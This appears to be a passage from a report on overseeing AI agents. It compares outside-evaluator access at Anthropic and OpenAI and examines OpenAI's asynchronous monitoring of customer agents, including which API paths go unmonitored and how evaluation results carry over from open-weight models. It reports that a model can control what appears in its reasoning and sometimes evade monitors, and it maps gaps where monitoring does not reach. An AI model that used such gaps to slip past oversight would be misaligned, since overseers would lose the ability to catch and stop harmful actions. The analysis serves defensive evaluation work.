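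Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR received this access in October. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers need its approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements, which it announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. The table combines Reuters' report on Anthropic with the OpenAI terms reported by two critics of the program, thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

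| Evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff Apollo may interview |
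| METR at OpenAI | Samples from versions of a model saved during one large training run, and records of that run | Only that run, until the two agree on a second assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals, including during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

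None of these descriptions mentions log-probabilities or prefilling. METR's staff at Anthropic can probably use both if Anthropic's own risk assessors can. But the rule against seeing the model's architecture might restrict detailed probability output, because such output can reveal the architecture.

In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried AL3 methods on a closed model. OpenAI has now let an outside group, Goodfire, examine its models' internals, though thezvi thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

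Critics also object that OpenAI's evaluators can't read the company's internal messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the program a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, a repost of a report by the US broadcaster NPR).

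The company with the maintenance agent gains little directly from these agreements, because the evaluators study models inside the laboratory and won't see what the agent does in the company's repository. They could still help customers by publishing measurements that need internal access, such as how closely a monitor's votes match its hidden log-probabilities.

### When the provider runs the monitor

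OpenAI also monitors customers' agents itself. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers every external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools and takes considerable computing power. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, which no customer's monitor can do.

But the monitor works asynchronously, so an action may be complete before it reacts. If the agent installs the bad package at step 17, the alert might not arrive until step 19. The company still has to check commands before running them, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* recommends keeping safeguards such as human approval for consequential actions.

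Whether OpenAI can stop the agent depends on how the company sends its requests. For the models that the system covers, the rules are:

| Type of request | Monitored | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, with persisted reasoning, a WebSocket connection or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses, with none of these | Yes | No, but the company can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions | No | No |

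The interface that gives an overseer the most controls therefore has no provider monitoring. If a company runs its agent on Luna through Chat Completions to get several samples per request, OpenAI cannot detect problems through this monitoring.

After an automatic stop, the API returns an error, and there is no general way to resume the conversation. The alert contains only an identifier, which the company's software uses to look up a category, the affected response and sometimes a short reason. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement may get no reason at all. The request_paused field shows only that OpenAI registered a block, so the company must check its own records to see whether the agent stopped.

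OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but its documentation doesn't include error rates. A company using the monitor can't estimate them as it would for its own monitor, because it can't read the reasoning that triggered an alert or run the monitor on its own labelled examples. The alerts also don't form a complete audit history. A day without alerts could mean the agent behaved well or the monitor missed something.

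Two findings suggest that OpenAI's monitoring could miss things. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors in adversarial tests. METR reported in October that outside testers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of testing. OpenAI says the customer system parallels the internal one, so it may share some of these weaknesses.

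Resampling could also cause OpenAI's monitor to send alerts or block the conversation. If an overseer draws 60 replies at a suspicious step, the monitor may detect several harmful commands but be unable to tell that the company's program never ran them. OpenAI's documentation doesn't cover this case, so the company should try resampling on a test job before using it on a live one.

### Do results from open-weight models carry over?

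A company or researcher with an open-weight model has all of these controls, but not on the models they need them for, such as GPT-6 or Claude. Much of the evidence on token probabilities, rare outputs and edited reasoning comes from open-weight models, often small ones, and some of those results may not hold for GPT-6 or Claude.

The mathematics of sampling carries over completely, because it doesn't depend on the model. Findings about software carry over if the provider uses similar software. Rounding errors, for example, should affect any large server that processes requests in varying batches.

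Findings about behaviour are much less reliable because they can change even between versions of one closed model. In Wang and colleagues' tests on bug fixes, they changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. An open-weight model from another developer is an even weaker substitute for Opus 4.6 than Opus 4.5 is.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

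Overestimating a monitor is more dangerous than underestimating it. An open-weight agent will often be less capable than the closed model it stands in for, and so perhaps worse at hiding what it does. A monitor that catches nearly all of the open-weight agent's harmful commands could therefore miss many of the closed model's.

The company can test some of these results cheaply. Suppose an open-weight agent installs from the unknown address in 5 percent of draws at step 17. If the Claude agent never does so in 60 draws, which would cost about $5 on Fable 5.2, that is good evidence that its rate is lower. If the open-weight agent's rate were one in 1,000, the same test would take about 3,000 draws and cost about $240 for each context.

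Even if these rates match, the two agents may be acting for different reasons. The company can test whether the old setup guide influences both of them by removing it before they begin, so that Claude has no earlier reasoning to lose, and comparing the rates again.
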